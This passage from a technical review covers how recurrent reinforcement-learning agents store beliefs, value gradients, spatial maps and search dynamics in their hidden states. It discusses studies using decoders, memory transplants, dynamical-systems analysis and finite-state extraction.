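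Lambrechts and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with continuous positions, in which an agent climbs a mountain using only a noisy reading of its altitude. They could not compute the belief exactly, so they approximated it with a particle filter, a set of possible states that they updated after each move and observation. In the harder version, the agent must also infer which of four directions it faced at the start. Its return rose sharply as mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

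### Variables that do not affect reward

The decline in task-irrelevant information mentioned earlier comes from tests in which the researchers added one or four variables that drifted at random and did not affect reward. The agent received a noisy reading of each. In the GRU, information about the maze kept increasing and information about the extra variables kept decreasing long after the policy had become optimal.

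Training did not remove all the irrelevant information. With four extra variables, the GRU still held more bits about them than about the maze, because they could take far more values. The BRC didn't follow the trend even with one extra variable, as its information about that variable didn't fall. With four, its information about the maze didn't rise and its return stayed low. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that this failure to filter might explain the BRC's poor performance, but unsuccessful training could equally explain both.

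The researchers also measured the GRU's hidden states while the agent took some or all of its actions at random. Information about the belief still increased over training under every policy they tried, though it was lower when more actions were random. The network had therefore learned a belief update that also works on histories its own policy would not usually produce. They attribute this partly to exploration during training, which exposed the network to varied histories.

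### Belief information in networks that only predict value

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs only to predict future reward, without taking actions. The training simulated an experiment in which a mouse smells an odour and receives a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials have no drink, so the mouse has to judge from how much time has passed whether to keep expecting one.

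In this version, the probability that a drink is coming is 0.9 just after the odour. If no drink has arrived by the time half of them normally would have, the probability falls to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) \approx 0.82$, and after 2.8 seconds it is zero. The full belief gives a probability for each of 25 states, which divide the waiting periods before and after the drink into steps of 0.2 seconds. The value is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

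A linear decoder applied to the hidden states of networks with 50 units explained 67% of the variance in the belief after training, compared with 41% before. In the version of the task where the drink always comes, the figures were 61% and 38%. Training made the belief easier to decode even though the training target was a single number at each step.

Networks with only two hidden units also learned to predict value accurately, but their hidden states contained much less information about the belief. How much of the belief a network stores beyond what its task requires therefore depends partly on how many units it has.

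Hennig and colleagues also found that decoding alone could not show how training had changed the networks. They took GRUs with random weights that made them respond to each input for a long time, and trained only a linear readout. Many of these networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and a linear decoder could also recover the belief from them.

The trained and untrained networks differed in how their hidden states changed over time. The researchers let each network settle into its resting state, gave it an odour or a reward, and counted how many steps it took to return. The belief takes longer to return after an odour than after a reward, because a reward may still arrive 14 steps after an odour, while the minimum wait between a reward and the next odour is only 10 steps. All the trained 50-unit networks also took longer to return after an odour. The untrained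 networks that predicted value best took about 200 steps after either event.

### Later tests of equivalence

Both studies showed that a decoder can recover belief information from the hidden state, but not that the hidden state contains only the belief. Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. A win followed by a loss on the left machine leads to the same belief as a loss followed by a win, but a network might represent these two histories with different hidden states. A decoder could then recover the belief from either hidden state, although the belief would not be enough to determine which hidden state the network was in.

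In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) trained one network to translate hidden states into beliefs and another to translate beliefs into hidden states. They then checked whether the translated states matched their targets and whether decisions based on them earned the same reward. By this standard, agents trained only on reward often failed to learn a compact belief state, even when they acted almost optimally.

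Adding a prediction task made the recurrent states match the belief more closely across a range of tasks. In this design, a recurrent network learns to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and a separate network chooses actions from its output. The reward signal used to train the policy doesn't change the recurrent network. In difficult tasks where the agent had to seek out information, only the agents with the prediction task learned optimal policies. The earlier finding that reward training produces belief information still holds, but Kuo and colleagues show that this information can be mixed with distinctions that are absent from the belief.

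### Why the value gradient may be enough

A network may be able to act well without the full belief. Leeftink and colleagues propose the minimum it would need in tasks with continuous states and actions, such as controlling a robot's joints. They use Pontryagin's minimum principle, a result from optimal control theory that gives conditions the best course of action must satisfy. The principle applies to costs, so $V$ in this part of the section is the lowest achievable remaining cost, which the agent tries to reduce.

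Suppose the state $x$ changes according to

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$$

where $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change, $u$ is the action, $f$ describes what happens without any action, and $g$ describes the effect of the action. The co-state $\lambda = \nabla_x V(x)$ contains one number for each state variable, which is the rate at which the remaining cost rises as that variable increases. If $c(u)$ is the cost of the action itself, the optimal action minimizes

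$$c(u) + u^\top g(x)^\top \lambda$$

The first term is the immediate cost of acting, and the second is the action's effect on future cost. No other part of the problem depends on $u$. An agent that knows how its actions affect the state needs only the co-state to choose the best action. It doesn't need the value itself, since adding a constant to the value everywhere wouldn't change the best action.

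A co-state is more informative than a value estimate, which is a single number, because it shows which changes in the state would reduce future cost. However, it helps choose only the present action and does not specify later ones, so finding a co-state in a hidden state would not be evidence of a plan.

### The oscillator task

The study's main test uses the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of the electrical activity of a nerve cell. It has two variables, a voltage $v$ and a second variable $w$ that counteracts it:

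$$\dot{v} = v - \frac{v^3}{3} - w + u, \qquad \dot{w} = v$$

Without control, the system settles into a repeating cycle. The agent has to bring both variables to zero and keep them there, using an action $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. Each episode lasts 10 time units, divided into 500 steps. The agent observes only $v/2$ and has to infer $w$ from the voltage history.

The cost accumulates at a rate of $0.1(v^2 + w^2) + 0.05u^2$, with a further penalty for the final state. The action directly affects only $v$, so the optimal action minimizes $0.05u^2 + \lambda_v u$, where $\lambda_v$ is the voltage component of the co-state. Setting the derivative to zero gives

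$$u = -10\lambda_v$$

cut off at $-1$ or $1$ when it would exceed those limits. If $\lambda_v = 0.04$, for example, a higher voltage would increase future cost, so the agent should apply $u = -0.4$.

The minimum principle also gives equations for how the co-state changes. For this system they are

$$\dot{\lambda}_v = -0.2v - (1 - v^2)\lambda_v - \lambda_w, \qquad \dot{\lambda}_w = -0.2w + \lambda_v$$

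The voltage appears squared, but the two parts of $\lambda$ are only multiplied by other quantities and added. In mathematical terms, the equations are affine in $\lambda$. A recurrent network could follow an equation of this kind with an update of the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

where $A_t$ and $b_t$ may depend on the observation but not on the previous hidden state.

The minimum principle fixes the co-state at the end of the episode, but a recurrent policy has to compute forward from the start. The policy can still track the co-state because the state and the time together determine it on an optimal path.

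### Which recurrent cells fit

The LSTM and GRU do not have affine updates, because their gates depend on the previous hidden state. Simplified versions called minLSTM and minGRU compute their gates from the input alone, so they fit the theory, as do most state-space models. Among the state-space models, the linear recurrent unit (LRU) uses the same $A$ at every step, while the selective model S6 changes $A$ with the input.

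An affine update can also carry belief information, so the choice of cell doesn't settle which of the two a network stores. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows this by taking the logarithm of the belief. Suppose an agent in a T-maze receives repeated hints about the treasure's location, each correct 80% of the time. Each "up" hint multiplies the odds of "up" by 4, which adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ to their logarithm, and each "down" hint subtracts the same amount. A linear memory can keep this running total exactly.

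The method is exact when the environment's state changes deterministically. When the state changes randomly, the agent must add probabilities before taking the logarithm, which a linear update cannot do. For environments with a small amount of randomness $\varepsilon$, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear memory that gradually discounts old evidence. Its error rate in identifying the true state shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, as does that of the best nonlinear method.

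### Comparing hidden states with the true state

Leeftink and colleagues calculated 500 optimal trajectories for the oscillator, together with their co-states. They then ran trained policies from the same starting points and fitted a linear decoder from each policy's 64 hidden units to the optimal co-state. They tested ten separately trained networks for each type of cell.

A hidden state that contained only an estimate of $v$ and $w$ would also partly predict the co-state, which depends on both. The present-state baseline, here a linear decoder fitted to the true state, reached an $R^2$ of 0.870 on the optimal trajectories, which is the maximum for a memory that only tracks the state.

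However, each policy visits different states, and a straight line fits the relation between state and co-state better in some regions than in others. The researchers therefore recalculated the ceiling for the states each policy visited. The table gives the average scores and each cell's own ceiling, calculated as the score minus the reported difference.

| Cell | Affine update | Reward only: $R^2$ | Reward only: ceiling | With co-state loss: $R^2$ | With co-state loss: ceiling |
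|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.727 | 0.867 | 0.932 | 0.866 |
| GRU | No | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.950 | 0.862 |
| minGRU | Yes | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.860 |
| minLSTM | Yes | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.920 | 0.860 |
| LRU | Yes | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| S6 | Yes | 0.909 | 0.860 | 0.920 | 0.860 |

When the networks were trained on reward alone, the decoder's score for predicting the co-state was 0.870 for the GRU, close to the ceiling of 0.867 available from the true state. The minGRU, minLSTM and LRU were also close to their ceilings, while the LSTM was far below its own. Only S6 exceeded its ceiling by more than two standard deviations. State estimation is therefore enough to explain how well the decoder predicted the co-state for most of these networks. An affine update didn't guarantee a better result, since three of the four cells with one did about as well as the GRU.

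The comparison could still miss some co-state information. A linear decoder recovered the true state imperfectly from the GRU's hidden state, with an $R^2$ of 0.929. Other information in the hidden state may have compensated for this error, but only a decoder given both the true state and the hidden state could reveal it.

A score above the ceiling can also come from a baseline that is too simple. The true state and the time completely determine the optimal co-state, but the linear baseline doesn't receive the time and cannot fit the nonlinear relation. S6 may have exceeded its ceiling by computing the co-state, but other nonlinear functions of the state, or a record of elapsed time, could also have raised its score.

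In this experiment, the action is a weighted sum of the hidden units, and the optimal action is $-10\lambda_v$ whenever that lies within the action limits. Any policy that acts almost optimally must therefore have a hidden state from which a linear decoder can recover $\lambda_v$ in that range. This guarantees that the agent uses $\lambda_v$, but it also makes decoding $\lambda_v$ weak evidence that the network follows the co-state equations internally.

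### Training the hidden state towards the value gradient

The researchers also trained networks with an auxiliary loss, an extra objective added to reward. (The foraging agents discussed later have a similar extra objective for predicting position.) During training, a second network called the critic estimates the value. The co-state loss penalizes the difference between the critic's gradient and a linear function of the policy's hidden state:

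$$L = \lVert W h_t - \nabla_{o_t} \hat{V} \rVert^2$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the observation $o_t$ because the agent has no access to the full state. In the oscillator task, the observation is a single number, so the loss directly trains the hidden state to predict only the voltage part of the co-state.

With this loss, the GRU's score rose from 0.870 to 0.950 and the LSTM's from 0.727 to 0.932. S6 improved only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.920. All the cells except the LRU now clearly exceeded their ceilings, which the researchers had recalculated because they depend on the states each policy visits. The LRU's score barely changed, for example, but its margin over the ceiling grew from 0.008 to 0.033 because its new policy visited states from which a linear decoder predicted the co-state less well. The LRU's fixed matrix may also have limited its score, since the co-state equation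 contains the factor $1 - v^2$, which changes with the voltage.

The two largest improvements came from the cells that do not fit the theory. Leeftink and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the type of recurrence. The loss also improved state tracking, raising the GRU's score for the true state from 0.929 to 0.985, so better state estimates account for part of the gain.

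The same loss increased average return for LSTM, GRU and S6 policies on two simulated humanoid robots, although S6 gained little. These gains make the loss useful for training, but they don't show that policies trained only on reward use value gradients, because an extra objective can improve a network by teaching it information it would not otherwise have learned.

### Belief and value gradient as accounts of memory

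Leeftink and colleagues describe the two accounts as "nested rather than opposed". The belief contains all the information that could matter to a decision, and the co-state is the part that the action depends on. Their clearest example is a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The best estimate of the state, $\hat{x}$, is then enough for optimal control, and the ideal hidden state is

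$$h = P\hat{x}$$

where $P$ is a fixed matrix determined by the dynamics and the costs. Since $P$ has an inverse, anyone who knows $h$ can calculate $\hat{x}$, and the reverse. A linear decoder would recover both perfectly, and no decoding experiment could determine which of them the network "really" represents. The oscillator can separate the two accounts only because its equations are nonlinear and its action is limited.

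Unlike in the linear example, the agent in many other tasks must account for how uncertain its estimate is. Kuo and colleagues used one such task, in which a treasure is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger door gives −100, and listening for the tiger before choosing gives −1. If the probability that the tiger is behind a given door is $p$, the expected reward for opening that door is $10(1-p) - 100p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below $1/11$. An agent that stored only its best guess about the tiger's location would lack the information to decide whether to listen again. The value-gradient theory doesn't cover this case directly, because the tiger's location is not a continuous quantity. For nonlinear systems with hidden variables, the theory's mathematical support is also limited to local approximations.

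*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares several ways of encoding a belief for a policy across eight tasks, keeping the rest of the system the same. Encodings that allowed accurate reconstruction of the belief were not necessarily good inputs for control. Pretraining an encoder on a task-specific target produced large gains when the target captured what decisions depended on, which favours a memory smaller than the full belief. But such pretraining could hurt performance when it discarded uncertainty the agent needed to decide whether to gather more information.

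## Spatial memory in agents that navigate without vision

In a T-maze, researchers can list every possible state and calculate the belief exactly. They can't do this for an agent in an unfamiliar house, because the belief would need a probability for every possible floor plan. They can still decode a map from the agent's hidden state, or give the hidden state to another agent and see whether it helps. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) did both in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

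### An agent that cannot see walls

The agent starts in a house it has never visited and has to reach a point a certain distance forward and to the side of its starting position. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the target.

An error-free sensor gives the agent its position and heading relative to the start. The agent also receives the target's coordinates, its own previous action and a signal when the target is within half a metre. It therefore never has to work out where it is, but it can only infer a wall when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than it should. The researchers found units in the hidden state that signal these collisions.

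The policy is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units that outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. Wijmans and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion steps in 483 digitized scenes, mostly homes. The reward at each step was the reduction in walking distance to the target, minus a small penalty, with a bonus of 2.5 for stopping at the target. The simulator calculates walking distance from the true floor plan, so the reward carries some information about the layout during training, but the agent receives no reward during testing.

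In 1,008 test episodes in 18 new buildings, the agent reached the target about 95% of the time. The researchers also measured path efficiency with a score called SPL. A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{d}{\max(\ell, d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest route and $\ell$ is the length of the agent's path. An agent that walks 16 m to a target 10 m away scores 0.625. The average was 62.9%, partly because the agent tends to follow walls.

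The researchers then trained agents of the same design, each in a single building, using coordinates fixed to that building. These agents, whose weights could store the floor plan, took almost the shortest possible paths, with an SPL of 99%.

### How much history the agent needs

Wijmans and colleagues measured how long a memory the trained agent needs by limiting it to its most recent $k$ steps of experience and varying $k$. By this measure, it uses about 1,000 steps.

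The figure is approximate because cutting off the earlier steps makes the episode look as if it began $k$ steps ago, and an agent that had really started there might have acted differently. Some of the drop in performance could therefore come from the unusual history. The researchers checked this by training new agents with a fixed memory limit, and these did better than the original agent under the same limit.

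Even so, an agent with a memory limit of 256 steps did not match one with unlimited memory. The researchers couldn't test a longer limit, since training with a limit of 128 steps already takes 128 times as much compute as ordinary training. They also suspect that their method harmed learning at longer limits by increasing the amount of data in each update. The evidence for a long memory is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 1,000 steps.

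### Giving the memory to a second agent

In the transplant test, the first agent walks from the start to the target. The researchers then copy its final LSTM state, including the memory cells, into a second agent, which has to travel from the same start to the same target. The second agent has the same design, sensors and coordinate system as the first. The researchers trained it separately to use the memories it received, without changing the first agent.

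The second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. The best sighted agents at the time scored 84% on the task, but they had not been given a memory of the building.

The 22-point difference overstates the value of the memory. The researchers could run the test only when the first agent had reached the target, and excluding its failures raises the first agent's own score to about 66%. Two comparison agents give a better estimate. One starts with an empty memory, and the other receives the memory of an untrained LSTM moved along the first agent's path. Compared with both, the trained memory raised SPL by 13 points and the success rate by 4 points.

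The researchers also had the second agent walk back from the target to the start. It did equally well, so the memory is useful for more than repeating the moves of the original trip.

To see where the improvement came from, they compared the two agents' paths. If the first agent wanders into a side room and comes out again while the second walks straight past, the first path's points in that room are far from the second path, but every point on the second path is close to the first. They therefore measured how much of the detour the second agent removed by taking the average distance from points on the first path to the second path and subtracting the average distance from points on the second path to the first.

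| Memory given to the second agent | SPL, start to target | Detour removal, start to target | Detour removal, target to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72% | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| From an untrained LSTM | about 72% | 0.23 m | 0.25 m |
| From the trained agent | 85.0% | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |

The second agent also crossed parts of the floor that the first had never touched, for example by cutting diagonally across a room. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point of the first path, and 0.55 m on the return trip. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory contains inferences about unexplored space. But the second agent had also trained in hundreds of buildings, so its weights could encode the fact that the middle of a room is usually clear. The shortcuts show that the memory and this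 general knowledge together are enough to cross unexplored space, but they don't show which network made the inference.

The transplant shows that a policy can use the stored information to choose better actions in a new building. A map decoder can't show this, because it may extract information in a form that no policy could act on. The transplant doesn't show that the first agent used all the information the second one did, because the second agent was trained separately to use the memory. The first agent performed worse when the researchers shortened its memory, which is evidence that it relied on that memory.

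Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, show an agent benefiting from its own memory in this way. They returned a maze agent to the start after each success without clearing its hidden state, and its routes became shorter over repeated attempts. The agent had trained with these resets, so keeping information for the next attempt was useful during training. This was not true for the blind agent, because its episodes ended at the target.

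### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a neural network to draw a floor plan from the blind agent's final state. It predicted whether each square was free or blocked, but only within 2.5 m of places the agent had visited. They tested it on 5,000 episodes in new buildings.

They scored each map by its intersection over union (IoU), the number of squares that are free in both the predicted and the true map divided by the number that are free in either. The average IoU was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained LSTM's. If the predicted and true maps each contain 100 free squares, they share about 49 at an IoU of 32.5% and about 22 at 12.5%.

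The decoder could often predict places the agent had never visited. For example, when the agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder tended to draw another wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The researchers note that these predictions also require knowledge of how buildings are usually laid out, which the decoder learned during its own training.

The comparison with the untrained LSTM shows that learning to navigate made the hidden state more informative about the building, but not that the hidden state contains anything like a floor plan. A decoder that recovered only the agent's path could mark the path as free and estimate the surroundings from the usual width of rooms and corridors. To test whether the hidden state holds more than the path, researchers would have to give a second decoder the true path and measure how much adding the hidden state improves its map.

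### Detours the agent appears to forget

The researchers next tried to decode where the agent had been. For each offset $k$, they trained a small neural network to predict the displacement between the agent's current position and its position $k$ steps earlier. As a control, they trained decoders on hidden states from unrelated episodes. For positions 100 steps earlier, the average error was 1.0 m with the correct hidden state and 3.2 m with an unrelated one.

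This control is weaker than it looks because a decoder that used only the agent's present position would beat it without any memory of the route. The agent's sensor gives its position relative to the start, and an agent 10 m from the start was probably closer to it 100 steps ago.

The decoders recovered positions on detours less accurately than positions on the rest of the route. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what it needs to reach the target. They labelled detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any stretch that roughly formed a loop. About 62% of the episodes contained at least one detour, and the average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.2 m.

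Forgetting of this kind would make sense, because after leaving a dead end, the agent needs to remember not to go back in but no longer needs the path it took inside. Lambrechts and colleagues found that irrelevant information declined similarly in their GRUs.

Detours are also harder to guess, however. A decoder given only the start and the present position could place earlier positions between them, which would work for a direct route but fail for a loop. The agent might also store detours in a different form, which a decoder trained mostly on ordinary stretches would miss. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) addresses this second problem in an LSTM that controls an aircraft. A probe trained on uninterrupted flights may fail after an interruption even though the hidden state still contains the information, so the paper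 also trains probes on interrupted flights. Training separate decoders on detours would help here in the same way.

### Agents that can see

There is only weak evidence that agents with a camera build better maps than blind agents. Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with agents that had a depth camera, and their two measures gave conflicting results. The untrained network had the higher IoU, at 42.9% against 40.1%. The trained network had the higher balanced accuracy, which gives free and blocked squares equal weight, at 61.8% against 53.1%.

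A decoder that marked every square as free would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its IoU would equal the share of squares that are free, which can be high. The untrained network's balanced accuracy of 53.1% is close to that, so its higher IoU is weak evidence of a better map. The researchers consider the result inconclusive. They suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and seeing the walls may give an agent an easier solution. They could not run the transplant test on sighted agents, whose paths were already too efficient to improve.

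Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues had earlier found that sighted agents encode which locations they can reach and how far they have come from the start (*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, 2022). An agent can use this information to avoid obstacles without a map of the building.

In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a real robot with a camera, depth sensors and a GRU policy. They decoded a map of the 3 m square around the robot from the policy's hidden state. The map matched the building well, even near doors and transparent walls, but had large errors in the area that the depth sensors don't cover. If the hidden state had kept a good record of walls the robot had just passed, the decoder should have been able to fill in this area. The map may therefore depend more on current sensor readings than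 on memory.

Janny and colleagues also erased the robot's hidden state at regular intervals. The robot reached its target in every run under its default settings, in 85% of runs when they erased it every 30 seconds, and in 75% when they erased it every 3 seconds. Each test had at most 20 runs, so a difference of 5 points is about one run. The robot lost track of where it had already searched and got stuck, but it could usually find its way with only a few seconds of memory. By contrast, the blind agent performed worse even with 256 steps of memory.

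Memory in simpler agents also depends on the available cues. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) suggests that its LSTM agent, when given detailed visual input, relied on something closer to visual search, because it could see information about the goal directly. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained recurrent agents to stop in a reward zone on a track. The agents could learn to stop at a visible cue or, without one, to estimate their position from their speed. The blind agent in the 2023 study did not need to estimate its position, because its sensor supplied it.

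### Whether the memory concerns the future

A map supports planning, but it isn't a plan, because it shows which squares are free and not which ones the agent will cross. The transplanted memory worked equally well for trips in opposite directions.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained their position decoders on later steps, to look for information about the future. Ten steps ahead, the decoders did better than the control. This result doesn't require a plan, because the agent can move at most 2.5 m in ten steps and its sensors already supply its heading and the direction of the target. Further ahead, the decoders' error in metres was no lower than the control's, and when the researchers divided the error by the distance the agent moved, the decoders did worse than the control.

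This difference between past and future strengthens the case for memory. In the earlier example, past and future positions were equally easy to decode because the agent moved slowly along a line. The blind agent has access to the direction of both the start and the target, so its present position should help decode past and future positions about equally well. The decoders did much better on past positions, which suggests that the hidden state contains a real record of the route.

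The researchers found that the decoders made their largest errors about the future when the agent later turned back. They argue that the agent would not have taken that path if it had known it would have to turn back. The decoders might have recovered a route that the agent intended to take but had to abandon, or they might have simply extended its present course towards the target. A baseline that predicts the future from the agent's present position, heading and target could separate these explanations.

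Janny and colleagues make the stronger claim that their robot's hidden state contains a plan. A linear probe of that state predicted the robot's position about six seconds ahead with an average error of 0.77 m, and they argue that this requires a plan because the future position depends on future actions. But the robot's speed and target also limit where it can go. When they gave the probe the target and one of the robot's actions, the error fell to 0.44 m. The robot took that action immediately before the predicted moment, so the improvement came partly from information about the future that the hidden state did not supply.

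Their other evidence is the robot's value estimate. In one episode, people were blocking a doorway, and the estimate fell as the robot tried other ways round, then jumped when it gave up on a dead end and turned back. The blind agent's value estimate also depends on the layout, because its reward is based on the remaining walking distance. But estimating value is not the same as planning, and Janny and colleagues found no evidence of correct long-term plans. They describe the robot following long routes that a person would quickly have recognized as hopeless.

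## Hidden-state trajectories in odour tracking and repeated mazes

A decoder can recover a robot's position from the hidden state at a single moment, but it doesn't show whether that information will still be there a hundred steps later. That depends on how the update equation changes the hidden state at each step, which researchers study using dynamical systems theory.

### Principal components, fixed points and the Jacobian

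A hidden state with 64 units is a point in a 64-dimensional space, and an episode is a path through that space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. For example, if two units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the first component is the diagonal along which they rise and fall together, and it accounts for 95% of their combined variance. A plot of the first two or three components often shows the shape of the path, but it can leave out a direction that has only 1% of the variance and still determines the action.

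A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged while the observation stays the same. Consider a network with one unit and no input:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$$

The unit settles at about 0.96 from any positive starting value and at about −0.96 from any negative one. Both points are attractors, since nearby states return to them. Zero is also a fixed point, but it is unstable because any small push moves the unit away from it. This unit can store indefinitely whether the walker's bush had berries, whereas the value in a leaky unit fades.

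The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the new hidden state with respect to the old one. It describes how a small difference $\delta$ between two hidden states changes in one step, $\delta_t \approx J\delta_{t-1}$. With one unit, $J$ is a single number, which is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at the two attractors, so a small difference doubles near zero and shrinks by about 83% near an attractor. With many units, the eigenvalues of $J$ determine how a difference changes along different directions. It shrinks where the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, grows where it is above 1, and barely changes where it is close to 1.

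Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, applied these ideas to trained networks. Running a network forward will find its attractors but not its unstable fixed points, so they searched for hidden states that change very slowly or not at all. A slow point can be as useful as a true fixed point if the task ends before the state has drifted far.

One of their networks, with 1,000 units, received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three input lines and had to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each. This requires $2^3 = 8$ memories, and the researchers found eight attractors, one for each. They also found saddles between the attractors. These are fixed points that are stable in every direction except one. When the researchers increased the strength of a pulse from zero, the network's state moved closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to another memory.

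A second network had to output the average of the last two pulses. The pulses could take any value in a range, so a few separate attractors would not have been enough. The network developed a plane of slow points. Its hidden state hardly moved along the plane's two directions and returned quickly to the plane along the other 98. The researchers could see the state drift along the plane when they ran the network for 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

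### Tracking an odour in changing wind

Sussillo and Barak trained their networks directly on the correct outputs. An agent's hidden state is harder to analyse, because the agent's actions affect what it observes next. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) studied such agents in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, using simulated insects that fly towards the source of an odour. The source releases puffs of odour, which drift downwind and spread out. The agent senses the odour concentration at its own location and the wind relative to its body, 25 times a second for up to 12 seconds. It often senses no odour, because the plume has gaps and the wind changes direction.

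The policy has an ungated recurrent layer of 64 units. Singh and colleagues trained 14 agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and analysed the best five. They rewarded the agents mainly for reaching the source.

The agents' behaviour depended on more than their current observation. When the wind turned by 45°, the odour already in the air stayed where the old wind had carried it, and the agents continued along the centreline of the plume, at about 45° to the new wind. They could not have determined the direction of that line from a single reading of wind and odour, so they must have used earlier readings or simply kept to their earlier course.

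The first five to eight principal components explained 90% of the variance in the hidden state. Singh and colleagues plotted the states along the leading components and coloured them by variables that might help the agent. They found orderly patterns for the agent's heading and the time since it last encountered the odour.

They also found two running averages with a linear fit. The first was of odour concentration over roughly the last 6 to 12 steps, with an $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.92 in the five agents. The second was of how often the agent had entered the odour over the last 40 to 62 steps, with a weaker fit ($R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.71).

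These variables all describe the past or the present, and some would be easy to decode from almost any recurrent network. A leaky unit that receives the odour signal automatically computes a running average of it, so a decoder might find that average even in an untrained network. When the wind is steady, the current wind reading gives most of the information about heading. Decoding the time since the last odour is more informative, because an agent outside the plume senses zero concentration whether it last detected odour one second ago or three.

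To test whether the four variables mattered for behaviour, the researchers trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's next action. Adding the variables to the current observation raised accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points, and time since the last odour was always one of the two most useful inputs. However, the researchers calculated these inputs from the agent's history and did not alter its hidden state, so the result shows that past odour helps predict the action but does not show that the action depends on the patterns they saw in the plots.

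They also trained feedforward networks that received between 2 and 12 steps of past observations. A longer history improved performance when the wind changed direction but had no significant effect when the direction was constant. The recurrent agents generally did better than all of these networks.

### After the scent is lost

Singh and colleagues divided the behaviour into three phases, choosing the boundaries by eye. While the agent regularly meets the odour, it flies towards the source or skims the edge of the plume. After about half a second without odour, it makes large, irregular movements across the wind. After one to one and a half seconds, depending on the agent, it begins to spiral or swing from side to side.

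An analysis of recurrent networks trained to track odour plumes found no fixed points. In four of the five agents, the hidden state followed a funnel-shaped path while the agent tracked the plume and an approximate limit cycle, a loop to which nearby paths return, after the agent lost the plume. The loop alone is weak evidence that the agent was planning its search. As an agent circles, the wind reaches it from each side in turn, so its own movement produces a repeating input that can drive the hidden state around a loop.

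The researchers estimated how long the hidden state retains information by converting each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Jacobian with magnitude below 1 into a timescale:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln |\lambda||}$$

A timescale is the number of steps in which a difference in the hidden state falls to 37% of its size. Most timescales were within about 12 steps, or half a second, and the researchers concluded that the task mainly needs short memories. However, the longest timescale in each agent was between 56 and 117 steps. After 30 steps without odour, a difference with a timescale of 12 steps has fallen to 8% of its original size, while one with a timescale of 56 is still at 59%. A few slow directions could therefore determine when the agent switches to lost behaviour, even though differences along most directions fade quickly.

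### Atari policies as finite-state machines

Another way to study how a hidden state evolves is to replace it with a small number of discrete states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for agents that play Atari video games with a GRU of 32 units. They trained small networks to compress the hidden state and the features of the game image into codes made of −1, 0 and 1, and inserted these networks into the policy. They then listed every code the policy used, recorded which state followed which, and merged states that led to the same actions under all observations.

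In the resulting machine, each state has one action and the next observation determines the next state. In three artificial tasks where the researchers knew the smallest correct machine, they recovered it in 11 of 12 tests. For the Atari games, they repeated the process with four combinations of code lengths, which gives the ranges in the table.

| Game | States | Distinct observations | Original score | Machine's score |
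|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The smallest Pong machine has three states, one for each action, and the current observation alone determines the next state, so the policy plays perfectly without memory. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy ignores the screen and plays a fixed opening followed by a repeating sequence of moves, which works because the researchers used versions of the games without randomness.

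In Bowling, training has stored the sequence of moves in the weights, and the hidden state only tracks the agent's position in that sequence. A decoder could predict every later move from the machine's current state, even though the policy doesn't work out those moves during the game.

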